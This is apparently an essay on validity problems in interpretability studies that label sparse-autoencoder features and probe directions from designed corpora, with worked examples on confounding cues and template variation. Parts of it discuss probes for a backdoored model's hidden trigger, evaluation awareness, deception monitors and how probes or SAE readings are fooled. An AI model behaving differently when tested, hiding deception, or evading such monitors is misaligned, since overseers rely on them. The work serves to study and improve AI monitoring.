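# Threats to Validity in Activation-Based Interpretability Studies

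## How features are labelled from designed corpora

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network has learned by examining its internal workings as well as its outputs. In one common type of study, researchers look inside a language model for a single concept, such as apology, deception or multi-step reasoning. They write or select some texts that contain the concept and others that do not, then run the model on all of them. They find the internal features that respond differently to the two groups and name those features after the concept. The collection of texts is called a designed corpus, and the name given to a feature is its label. A threat to validity is a specific reason why a conclusion from such a study, including the label, may be wrong.

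### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, often made up of several thousand numbers, called activations. In the transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as a shared channel between the model's components. An activation vector from a middle layer therefore combines the identity of the current token with what earlier layers have added about its context.

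The smallest unit that anyone might label is a neuron, a component that outputs one number per token. In a clean case, a neuron's output would be large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing it would push the model's text towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are messier than this and respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their patterns overlap. (Overlap is not the only possible cause. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that rotating two perpendicular patterns by 45 degrees makes two neurons respond to both concepts, with no overlap and no loss of information.)

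For this reason, much of the field has moved from studying neurons to studying directions. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation vector. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gives a score for how far the activation extends in that direction.

If researchers already know which concept they want, they can fit a probe, a simple classifier or direction for detecting the concept in activations. One way is to average the activations over texts with the concept and subtract the average over texts without it. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which such a probe was used on a model that behaved normally until a trigger in the prompt switched on a hidden harmful policy. The probe came from a tiny designed corpus, in which the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" was answered "yes" or "no", and it separated triggered from untriggered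 inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what its makers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns thousands of directions at once, without a list of concepts. It has two parts:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=Dz+c$$

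Here $h$ is an activation vector from the language model. The encoder computes one weighted sum of $h$ per feature, adds an offset, and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function). The numbers in $z$ are the feature activations, and for any given token nearly all of them should be zero. The decoder stores one direction per feature, as a column of $D$. It multiplies each direction by that feature's activation and adds everything up, together with a constant $c$. The sum, $\hat h$, should come close to the original $h$. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over activations from a large body of text:

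$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The sum is a sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the training will give up for fewer active features. Counting the active features would express the goal more directly, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training cannot minimize it directly. Training could lower the penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder columns, so most designs fix the length of each column at one. The penalty also pulls activations below their proper size. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping only the $k$ largest activations for each token, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

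The full set of features from one training run is called a dictionary, and the designer chooses its size. If $h$ has 2,048 numbers and the designer wants eight times as many features, the dictionary has 16,384 entries. Shi and colleagues cite a much larger dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million ever activate. These counts do not measure how many concepts the model represents, and Shi and colleagues call the entries "latents" to keep that question open. "Feature" is the more common word, and used loosely it means any unit of analysis that gets a label, whether a neuron, a direction or a dictionary entry.

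### From texts to a name

Training gives each dictionary entry a direction and a number but no label. The most familiar way to label a feature is to run the model over a large corpus of natural text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and describe what they share. Often a language model writes the description. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), for instance, prompts a model to describe one general pattern in at most 30 words, without describing incidental words. It then uses a second prompt to have a model predict, from the description, which of eight passages should activate the feature. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) formalize this kind of search as choosing, for a fixed feature, the concept from a candidate set that is most similar to the feature's activations on a given dataset.

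A designed corpus turns the search around. The concept is fixed, and the researchers look through the dictionary for features that match it.

Suppose a team wants to know where a model represents apology. It writes 10 apology templates, each a fixed wording with a slot, such as "I am so sorry that I ___", and 10 complaint templates, such as "I am really annoyed that you ___". It puts the same 50 fillers ("lost the parcel", "forgot the appointment") into every slot, so the two groups of texts do not differ in what went wrong. This produces 1,000 sentences, half of them apologies. The team runs the model on them, records the activations at one middle layer, and passes those activations through an SAE with 16,384 features.

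The SAE gives one value per feature per token, but "apology" is a property of whole sentences, so the team has to pool over tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) followed this procedure with reasoning and non-reasoning texts. It took the maximum over tokens because the maximum keeps the most salient response and depends less on text length. Averaging is the main alternative. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, average the model's activations over the last 32 tokens before they apply the SAE. The choice matters because a single word can set the score of an entire sentence under the maximum.

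Next comes the ranking. Ma and colleagues' main measure is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two group means in units of the pooled standard deviation:

$$d=\frac{\bar a_{+}-\bar a_{-}}{s_{\text{pooled}}},\qquad s_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{\frac{(n_{+}-1)s_{+}^2+(n_{-}-1)s_{-}^2}{n_{+}+n_{-}-2}}$$

The plus and minus signs mark texts with and without the concept, $\bar a$ is the mean pooled activation, $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the number of texts. Suppose feature 9,310 has a mean of 6.0 on the apologies and 1.5 on the complaints, with standard deviations of 2.5 and 1.5. The pooled standard deviation is then about 2.06, and $d$ is about 2.2. By convention, a $d$ above 0.8 is a large effect.

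AUROC serves as an alternative score or as a check. 500 apologies and 500 complaints form 250,000 apology-complaint pairs. If the apology has the higher activation in 235,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.94. Only the order of the activations matters, so a few extreme values cannot inflate the AUROC as they can a difference in means. Ma and colleagues tried both measures, along with the ratio of how often a feature activates in each group, and got consistent results. These measures score each feature separately. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes a variant that considers features jointly. It keeps the 16 to 256 features with the largest standardised differences, fits classifiers that use them together, and ranks each feature by its typical position across the fits.

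Finally, the team reads the sentences on which the top-ranked features are most active. For feature 9,310 these are all apologies, and the team names it the "apology feature". Ma and colleagues instead kept the 100 highest-ranked features in each experiment as candidates and treated the label as a hypothesis for further tests.

A designed corpus includes negatives, whereas a list of top-activating passages from natural text shows only where a feature is strongest, not where it is inactive. But the researchers choose every sentence in a designed corpus, so any other difference between their apologies and their complaints, such as the word "sorry", explains the activations as well as apology does. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for a feature description at three levels. They consider a label weakly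 supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and moderately supported if it predicts activation on unseen positives and negatives. Stronger support requires difficult negatives and counterexamples. The label for feature 9,310 is supported by negatives but has not been tested on unseen texts, so it has not yet reached the middle grade.

### Why a wrong label matters

People outside interpretability research have begun to rely on these names. Tatsat and Shater, who work at the bank Barclays, describe a monitor that reads a model's activations just before the model calls an external tool and estimates whether the call is necessary and how risky it is. A probe on the raw activations predicts better than one on SAE features, but they keep the SAE version because an auditor can trace its warnings to named features. How much this helps the auditor depends on how accurate the names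 are. Barez and colleagues also describe a method for erasing dangerous knowledge, which selects features by their descriptions and edits the model's weights accordingly. A wrong description would direct the edit at the wrong target. They also worry about false reassurance. In their hypothetical case, a safety team inspects the 1,000 SAE features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds none that contribute to deception. The team may then conclude that the model is safe when the deception lies elsewhere.

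### Four claims and four kinds of validity

Suppose that the team reports, "We found the model's apology feature." A reader could take the sentence in at least four ways.

| Claim | What it means for feature 9,310 | Kind of validity |
|---|---|---|
| The feature differs between these texts | Its activation is reliably higher on the 500 apologies than on the 500 complaints | Statistical |
| It tracks the concept in other texts | It also responds to apologies in letters, films and court transcripts, and not to other texts that merely share their wording | Construct |
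| The model uses it | The model's output would change if the feature's contribution changed | Internal |
| Other dictionaries and models have it too | A second SAE, or a different model, contains a counterpart | External |

The right-hand column comes from social science methodology. In 1957 the psychologist Donald Campbell separated internal from external validity, and in 1979 he and Thomas Cook expanded the pair to four types. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, give the version now in general use. They treat validity as the approximate truth of an inference, which makes it a property of conclusions rather than of methods, corpora, dictionaries or scores, so the same 1,000 sentences may support one conclusion but not another.

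Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether two variables vary together, and how strongly and reliably they do so. For feature 9,310, the variables are sentence type and activation. Of the four claims, this is the only one the labelling procedure addresses directly.

Construct validity concerns whether the general terms used to describe a study fit the particular things in it. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, use an imaginary experiment to show how a sound result can be mislabelled. A court sends half of its summoned jurors a plain reminder and the other half a postcard that threatens fines or imprisonment, and turnout in the second group rises by 10%. Because the assignment was random, something about the postcard caused the increase. But the threatening text was also longer, and if its length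 caused the increase, then "enforcement messages cause juror turnout" is false. Yan and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which a neuron in a chest X-ray model is labelled "lung opacity" but responds to markings that the hospital puts on its images.

Whether a label holds on other texts fits better under construct validity than under external validity, which covers variation in settings and treatments. "Apology" is a general word, and the ten templates are only examples of it. If feature 9,310 does not activate on apologies in any other wording, its label is wrong, whereas the label could still be right if a second dictionary had no matching feature. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types*, a web page that adapts the same tradition to circuits (groups of model components that together carry out a task), instead places generalisation from a single set of prompts under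 external validity.

Internal validity concerns cause and effect. In a designed-corpus study, the researchers control the text and the text determines the activations, so changing the sentences is what changes the feature. The doubtful causal link is the one from the feature to the model's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a model represents from information that enters its computation, and cites models that encode linguistic properties their task does not require. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature, a standard that feature 9,310 has not met. Testing causal relevance requires an intervention, either ablation, which removes a feature's contribution, or steering, which adds its direction. The conclusion also depends on which output is measured. Tatsat and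 Shater set their top features to zero and measured the effect on their own probe, which they say is evidence about the monitor and not about how the model decides to call a tool.

Establishing one of these kinds of validity does not establish the others. For example, feature 9,310 might respond to the word "sorry" rather than to apology as such. Its label would then be wrong, even though the model might well use the feature to make "no problem" a more likely reply.

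External validity concerns whether a finding holds beyond the conditions of the study, which for a label include the dictionary and the model. Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, alone contains more than 400 SAEs, so any single dictionary is one of many the team could have chosen. Barez and colleagues find less support for the idea that separately trained networks arrive at the same internal representations than for the idea that they arrive at similar algorithms. A claim to have found *the* apology feature would depend on shared representations across models.

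## When a feature follows the wording and not the concept

Suppose all ten apology templates contain the word "sorry" and no complaint template does. "Sorry" is then a surface cue, which is a word, phrase or format that accompanies the concept in the corpus without being the concept. Because the concept and the cue vary together, they are confounded, and the 1,000 sentences cannot show whether feature 9,310 follows the concept or the cue.

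### Why more sentences do not help

Let $C$ be 1 for an apology and 0 for a complaint, and let $S$ be 1 if the sentence contains "sorry". If being an apology adds $\beta$ to the feature's activation and the word adds $\gamma$, the expected difference between the two groups is

$$\beta+\gamma\,\big[P(S=1\mid C=1)-P(S=1\mid C=0)\big]$$

In this corpus the bracket equals 1, so the team measures $\beta+\gamma$. The observed difference of 4.5 fits a pure apology detector ($\beta=4.5$, $\gamma=0$), a pure "sorry" detector ($\beta=0$, $\gamma=4.5$) and any mixture with the same sum. With 5,000 fillers in place of 50, the team would have 100,000 sentences and a much smaller standard error, but the bracket would still be 1, so it would only estimate the same sum more precisely. To estimate $\beta$ by itself, the team needs apologies without "sorry" or complaints that contain it.

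Testing on unseen sentences does not help either if the team splits its sentences at random, because both halves then contain the same templates and cue. Fomin (2026) measured how misleading such a split can be in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using probes trained to separate malicious from harmless prompts in 18 datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so anything that revealed a prompt's source also revealed its label.

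### Why sparsity may favour cues

Ma and colleagues, whose search for reasoning features supplied the labelling procedure described earlier, argue that SAEs are especially prone to this error. They model the activation vector of a reasoning text as

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

The vector $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that recurs in reasoning texts, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is the cue's strength. The vector $g$ represents everything that differs between reasoning texts, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is random and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, $v_2$ to $v_k$, and all $k$ directions are mutually perpendicular. Each coordinate of $g$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $1/(k-1)$, so the average squared length of $bg$ is $b^2$ however large $k$ is.

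The model then gives the SAE a perfect dictionary, a matrix $W$ whose columns are exactly $v_1$ to $v_k$, and asks which code $z$ minimises

$$\|h-Wz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

Without the penalty, the best code would reproduce $h$ exactly. With it, the best code moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets a coordinate to zero if it was smaller than that. (The columns are perpendicular, so each coordinate has its own separate solution.) The cue is a single coordinate of size $a$, and it keeps $a-\lambda/2$. The variable part has to share its length among $k-1$ coordinates, each with a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. As $k$ grows, nearly all of them fall below the threshold. Ma and colleagues prove that

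$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z^\star_{2:k}\|_2^2\;\le\; b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. Since $\phi(u)$ shrinks like $e^{-u^2/2}$ and $u^2$ is proportional to $k-1$, the recovered part shrinks exponentially with the number of directions.

For example, let $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.4$. The cue keeps 80% of its strength whatever $k$ is. The code retains about half of the variable part's squared length when that part occupies $k=4$ directions, about 1% at $k=100$, and less than 0.001% at $k=400$.

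The corresponding result for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest activations is weaker. The recovered fraction is at most $\frac{K}{k-1}\,[2\ln(2(k-1))+2]$, which is 46% when an SAE keeps 50 activations and the variable part has 2,000 directions.

Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments. A real SAE has to learn its dictionary, its directions are not perpendicular, and its encoder only approximates the best code. The variation within real reasoning texts is also unlikely to spread evenly in all directions.

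The conclusion depends more on a further assumption, that $g$ averages to zero. Everything that reasoning texts have in common must then lie along $v_1$, which the theory calls a cue. But if the language model had one direction for "reasoning is under way", active in every such text, that direction would take the place of $v_1$ in the mathematics, and the penalty would preserve it just as well. So the theorem shows that sparsity favours whatever is stable and low-dimensional, but not whether that is a word or a concept.

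### Injecting the cue

The experiments cover 22 configurations across six language models. The 14 configurations in the main text combine seven model layers with two reasoning corpora, one of worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and the other of general questions answered step by step. The non-reasoning texts come from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from each corpus and cut them into pieces of 64 tokens. In the main-text configurations, the average Cohen's $d$ of the 100 candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

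For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning corpus and inserted a few of them into non-reasoning texts, a method called token injection. The simplest strategies put three tokens at the front of the text, scatter them through it, or replace random words with them. Others insert pairs or triples of adjacent tokens, making eight strategies in all. The researchers compared 500 injected texts with 500 untouched ones and classified each feature by the strategy that raised its activation most.

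| Class | Criterion | Share of features, main text | Share, three further models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d\ge 0.8$, $p<0.01$ | 23–66% | 1–37% |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5\le d<0.8$, $p<0.01$ | 6–16% | 4–18% |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2\le d<0.5$, $p<0.05$ | 14–25% | 24–36% |
| Context-dependent | $d<0.2$ or $p\ge 0.05$ | 10–55% | 17–57% |

The main result is that a few inserted tokens activate 45% to 90% of the candidates. This range combines the first three classes in the main text, and the weakest of them has a very low threshold, a $d$ of 0.2. If activations are roughly normal, a $d$ of 0.2 means that a random injected text scores above a random untouched one only 56% of the time. Without that class, the range falls to 29–75%. In the three further models (Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models) it falls to 8–55%, so the strength of the effect depends heavily on the model.

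Taking the best of eight strategies makes the test easier to fail, although with 500 texts per group, sampling noise would rarely produce a $d$ of 0.2. Pooling by the maximum probably matters more, because it lets a single injected word set a text's score. Even with this pooling, injection does not always reproduce the activations seen on reasoning texts. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, on the mathematics corpus, injection raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning texts, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning texts.

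A feature that responds to injected words might still track reasoning. The word "therefore" is evidence that someone is reasoning, so a feature that tracks reasoning imperfectly might respond to it. Injection shows that the words are enough to raise the activation, but it doesn't show what else raises it.

Ma and colleagues therefore put the context-dependent features through a second test, with up to 20 features per configuration. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, a feature's top tokens and some strongly activating texts, and asked it to guess which pattern the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

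- Non-reasoning texts with the suspected pattern, which count if the feature reaches at least half of its maximum on the reasoning samples.
- Paraphrases of reasoning texts that keep the meaning, which count if the feature stays below 5% of that maximum.

The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found three valid counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features tested in the main text or the 117 tested in the other three models qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

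One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on passages such as a first-person calculation of how many stickers Jane has left and a description of someone who "thoroughly organized" cables and stocked a break room with coffee. It was not active on a version of the sticker problem without "I", "first" and "need to". The feature seems to detect first-person narration with sequence words and adverbs such as "effectively".

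The individual counterexamples are more informative than the score of 0 out of 248, because a search that adapts to each feature may defeat even a good detector. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that tiny changes to the input could manipulate SAE readings in most of their scenarios, without much effect on the language model's own activations. Gemini's counterexamples are ordinary readable prose, which makes them more relevant than adversarial strings, but the score doesn't measure how often a feature errs on text that nobody wrote to fool it. Ma and colleagues don't report an error rate on a fixed set of counterexamples written before anyone looked at the features. They also don't report results from running the same search on a positive control, a feature known to track some concept across wordings.

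Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One "non-reasoning" text is a plan for packing fragile china, and some paraphrases replace a worked calculation with a summary of the method. Gemini also made the final classification.

I put most weight on the finding that features chosen by this contrast are often cue detectors. The evidence that sparsity causes this is weaker. Mathematics solutions and web text differ in topic and style as well as in reasoning, so many selection methods would pick up cues from them, and the study does not include the same tests on directions found without a sparsity penalty. The candidate features also depend on the corpus. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both reasoning corpora.

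Ma and colleagues also report in their abstract that steering the features produced "minimal changes" on benchmarks, but the changes on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, were not minimal. When they steered Gemma-3-12B with each of its top three features, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The largest drop, 24 points, left accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the intervention may simply have disrupted the model's answers.

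### Crossing the concept with the cue

Ma and colleagues looked for cues after they had selected their features. A crossed design deals with a suspected cue when the researchers write the corpus, by including every combination of concept and cue. In the apology study, there would be four groups of sentences. The averages below are invented, but they show what the team would see if feature 9,310 detected mainly the word:

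| | With "sorry" | Without "sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Complaint | 5.6 | 1.5 |

The effect of apology, averaged over the two columns, is $\tfrac12[(6.0-5.6)+(1.8-1.5)]=0.35$. The effect of "sorry", averaged over the two rows, is $\tfrac12[(6.0-1.8)+(5.6-1.5)]=4.15$. The original corpus contained only the top-left and bottom-right groups, and their difference is 4.5, the sum of the two effects.

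Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied this design to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Earlier studies had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from user prompts and had taken success as evidence that the model represents being tested. But benchmark questions also look different, with lettered answer options and fixed layouts. Devbunova crossed context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or casual) and trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe saw only benchmark questions and casual user prompts in training, while the paired probe saw all four groups. The last two columns show how often each probe, at layer 24, classified a prompt as an evaluation:

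| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First turns of MuTual dialogues | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts from ShareGPT | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

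The standard probe follows the format in all four rows. Length does not explain this, because Devbunova matched the length distributions of the two groups used to train the probe. Formal language does not explain it either. When a language model rewrote user prompts in an academic tone but left them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations. The results were similar at the other layers reported, from 8 to 31.

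The rewriting briefly introduced its own cue. Some rewritten prompts contained a filled-in "Answer:" field, and the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations while those were present. After Devbunova removed them, the figure rose to 94–95%.

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe has learned the underlying concept. I think the design supports a weaker conclusion, that the paired probe does not rely on format alone. Both deployment groups come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and one is a rewritten version of the other, while the evaluation groups come from other datasets. A probe that detected the kinds of requests ShareGPT users make would therefore score nearly the same as one that detected deployment. The test prompts were a random 20% of the prompts in the same four groups, so the test could not distinguish between these two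 probes.

The perfect score on the MuTual prompts makes me more suspicious. MuTual tests reasoning about dialogues, but these prompts contain only the first turn, which leaves little to show that the text is part of a test. They are also shorter than the other prompts. Their source or length may well have been easier for the probe to detect than their purpose.

A prompt's source dataset is easy to read from activations. Fomin trained a classifier on SAE features to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Fomin also found that 28–44% of the top SAE features for detecting malicious prompts were dataset shortcuts, meaning that their weight in the malicious-prompt classifier collapsed or changed sign when a particular dataset was left out of training. To separate context from source, a follow-up to Devbunova's study would need deployment prompts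 from somewhere other than ShareGPT and evaluation prompts from new benchmarks, with both kept out of training.

### What each remedy rules out

A crossed design removes only the cues that its authors cross. Other remedies remove different ones:

| Remedy | In the apology study | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | Compare "I am sorry that I lost the parcel" with "I am sorry that you lost the parcel" | Anything the two sentences share, including "sorry" | The edited word itself |
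| Crossed design | Write apologies and complaints with and without "sorry" | "Sorry" as the sole explanation | Cues that nobody crossed, such as a first-person subject |
| Held-out templates | Select features on seven apology templates and test them on the other three | Wording found only in the first seven | Cues that all ten contain |
| Paraphrase | Rewrite the apologies freely, as in "Losing the parcel was my fault" | Dependence on the original wording, including cues nobody listed | Cues that survive the rewriting |
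| Cue injection | Add "sorry" to weather reports | If the activation stays low, that the word is sufficient by itself | Combinations of cues |

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built an evaluation-awareness direction from 16 minimal pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer of each of six models, the direction separated unseen benchmark prompts from real user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Using minimal pairs avoids training the direction on differences between datasets. However, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, the test prompts also differed in topic, style and length, and a direction learned from minimal pairs can still respond to those differences.

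Paired examples in a dataset are also not necessarily minimal pairs. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs each question with one true and one false answer. A classifier that saw only six surface properties of the answers, including negation, hedging and length, reached an AUROC of 0.715. On HaluEval QA it reached 0.973, largely because the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. Namjoo and colleagues then deleted the most revealing pairs from TruthfulQA, which reduced it from 790 pairs to 476 and lowered the AUROC to 0.528. Researchers can run such an audit before recording any activations, but it detects only the properties they choose to test.

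In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used labels to train an SAE with one entry reserved for each of six relations, such as birth city and employer. They trained on two question templates per relation and held out two more for testing. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the correct entry was the most active of the six for all questions in the training templates and for 91.2% of those in the held-out templates, compared with 17% expected by chance.

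This is much stronger evidence than a random split would give, but some held-out templates are close to the training ones. "Which college did … attend?" is in the training set, for instance, and "Which university did … attend?" in the test set. Yang and colleagues also generated freer rewordings with another language model, then left them out of the main experiments because GPT-2 often could not answer them. In the apology study, a held-out template that contains "sorry" would say nothing about the main suspect, so the team should split its templates by cue. (Results can also vary among equally good templates, which is a separate problem.)

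**Paraphrase** is the only remedy in the table that can expose a cue nobody has thought of. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an honesty direction with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions worded like those in its training set. When the questions were reworded, restructured, or translated into another language and back, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models.

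*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much smaller loss, 7.2%, for probes that detect whether an answer is correct. But its paraphrases only add an opening such as "Simply put" or "To be precise" and leave the answer itself unchanged, so the probes can still rely on any cue inside it. If a paraphrase changes too much, however, a drop in activation may mean that the concept has changed along with the wording.

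**Cue injection.** A related test keeps the wording and removes the concept. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect malicious requests, then had GPT-4o make the requests harmless, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified about 99% of the original requests correctly but only 8–37% of the harmless versions, and labeled the rest malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions of two of the datasets, accuracy recovered to 83–100%, which suggests that the probes had relied on phrasing. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data, so the texts alone gave reason to suspect a cue.

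For feature 9,310, I would start with the crossed design, since the word "sorry" is the most obvious alternative explanation, and use several wordings in each of the four groups. If apology still had an effect with "sorry" held constant, I would test the feature on free paraphrases from someone who had not seen the templates. Crossing every plausible cue soon becomes impractical because each new cue doubles the number of groups. Crossing apology with "sorry", a first-person subject and the past tense already requires 16. Some of those groups are also hard to fill with natural sentences, because people usually apologise in the first person and say "sorry". Some cues are part of what the concept means, so the team has to decide how much of the usual wording a sentence can lose and still count as an apology.

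## How much results change from one template to another

Suppose the team controls for the word "sorry" by writing apologies and complaints with and without it, and feature 9,310 still responds more strongly to the apologies. The corpus contains only the wordings that the team happened to write. The feature might respond much more weakly, or not at all, to an equally suitable template such as "I should never have ___".

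A template-bound effect is an activation difference that disappears or reverses when the template changes but the concept does not. It can come from a confound or from ordinary variation between templates. A confound such as "sorry" shifts the result in the same direction in every apology template, so adding more templates of the same kind does not reduce the error. Ordinary variation raises the activation in some templates and lowers it in others, so these errors tend to cancel as the number of templates grows. They may not cancel with one template, or even ten.

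In the original corpus, the feature's variance was $2.5^2=6.25$ on the apologies and $1.5^2=2.25$ on the complaints. Suppose that differences between templates account for 4 of the 6.25 and for 1 of the 2.25, and that the rest comes from differences between sentences with the same template. With 10 templates per group and 50 fillers in each, the standard error of the difference between the group means is about

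$$\sqrt{\frac{4+1}{10}+\frac{2.25+1.25}{500}}=0.71$$

Treating the 500 sentences in each group as independent would give a standard error of 0.13 instead of the correct 0.71. Using ten times as many templates would lower the correct figure to 0.23, while using ten times as many fillers would hardly change it. The observed difference of 4.5 is clearly distinguishable from zero with either standard error, but a difference of 1 would be 7.7 standard errors from zero by the incorrect calculation and 1.4 by the correct one.

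### Words as a sample

Herbert Clark (1973) named this problem in a psychology paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. A factor in an experiment is fixed if the values tested are the only ones of interest, and random if they are a sample from a larger population. The fallacy is to treat the words or sentences tested as fixed and then draw a conclusion about language in general.

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates the fallacy with two possible titles for one brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second, but an analysis that treats the six words as fixed supports only the first.

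Clark's remedy was to run one test across participants and another across items, then combine the two into a single statistic (recounted in Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008). Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments to measure how often each test gave a false positive. In extreme cases, either test alone did so at ten or more times the intended rate. The combined statistic was very conservative when the items differed little.

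Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, recommend a mixed model, which estimates the variation between participants and between stimuli together. A version for the apology study would have templates and fillers in those roles:

$$y_{ij}=\mu+\beta C_i+t_i+f_j+e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the feature's activation on template $i$ with filler $j$, $C_i$ is 1 for an apology template and 0 for a complaint template, and $\beta$ is the effect of apology. The terms $t_i$ and $f_j$ are the deviations specific to each template and each filler, and $e_{ij}$ is the residual. Treating templates as fixed means assuming that every $t_i$ is zero, which makes the standard error of $\beta$ too small.

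The correction can be large. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed brain scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 fearful or angry faces and three geometric shapes. In the standard analysis, the amygdala responded more to faces than to shapes with a $z$ of 26, where $z$ is the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. When they treated stimuli as a random factor, the $z$ fell to 2.8. The $z$ for the difference between angry and fearful faces fell from 3.3 to 0.7. The estimated averages barely changed, but their uncertainty grew. As expected, the correction was smaller when a task used more stimuli. The average $z$ across the brain fell by 4% for an arithmetic task that drew on more than 7,000 problems, compared with 45% for a language task in which nearly everyone received the same six stimuli.

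Stimuli such as templates are random in Westfall and colleagues' sense if others could have served the purpose as well, even if researchers chose them carefully. The digits in a study that uses all ten are not random in this sense. Likewise, if a company's monitor will only read prompts in one format, its developers can treat that format as fixed. But a team that labels a feature an "apology feature" is also describing apologies it did not write, so its templates are a sample.

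### An early case from computer vision

Neuron labels in image models have proved similarly unstable. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled the neurons of a scene-recognition network twice by the same method, once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from Pascal. The method compares the parts of each image where a neuron is highly active with the parts that people have marked as showing a concept. Of the 123 neurons with a strong enough match in both datasets, 69 got very different labels. (This count is from the appendix, which lists every neuron; the main text gives 60.) Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

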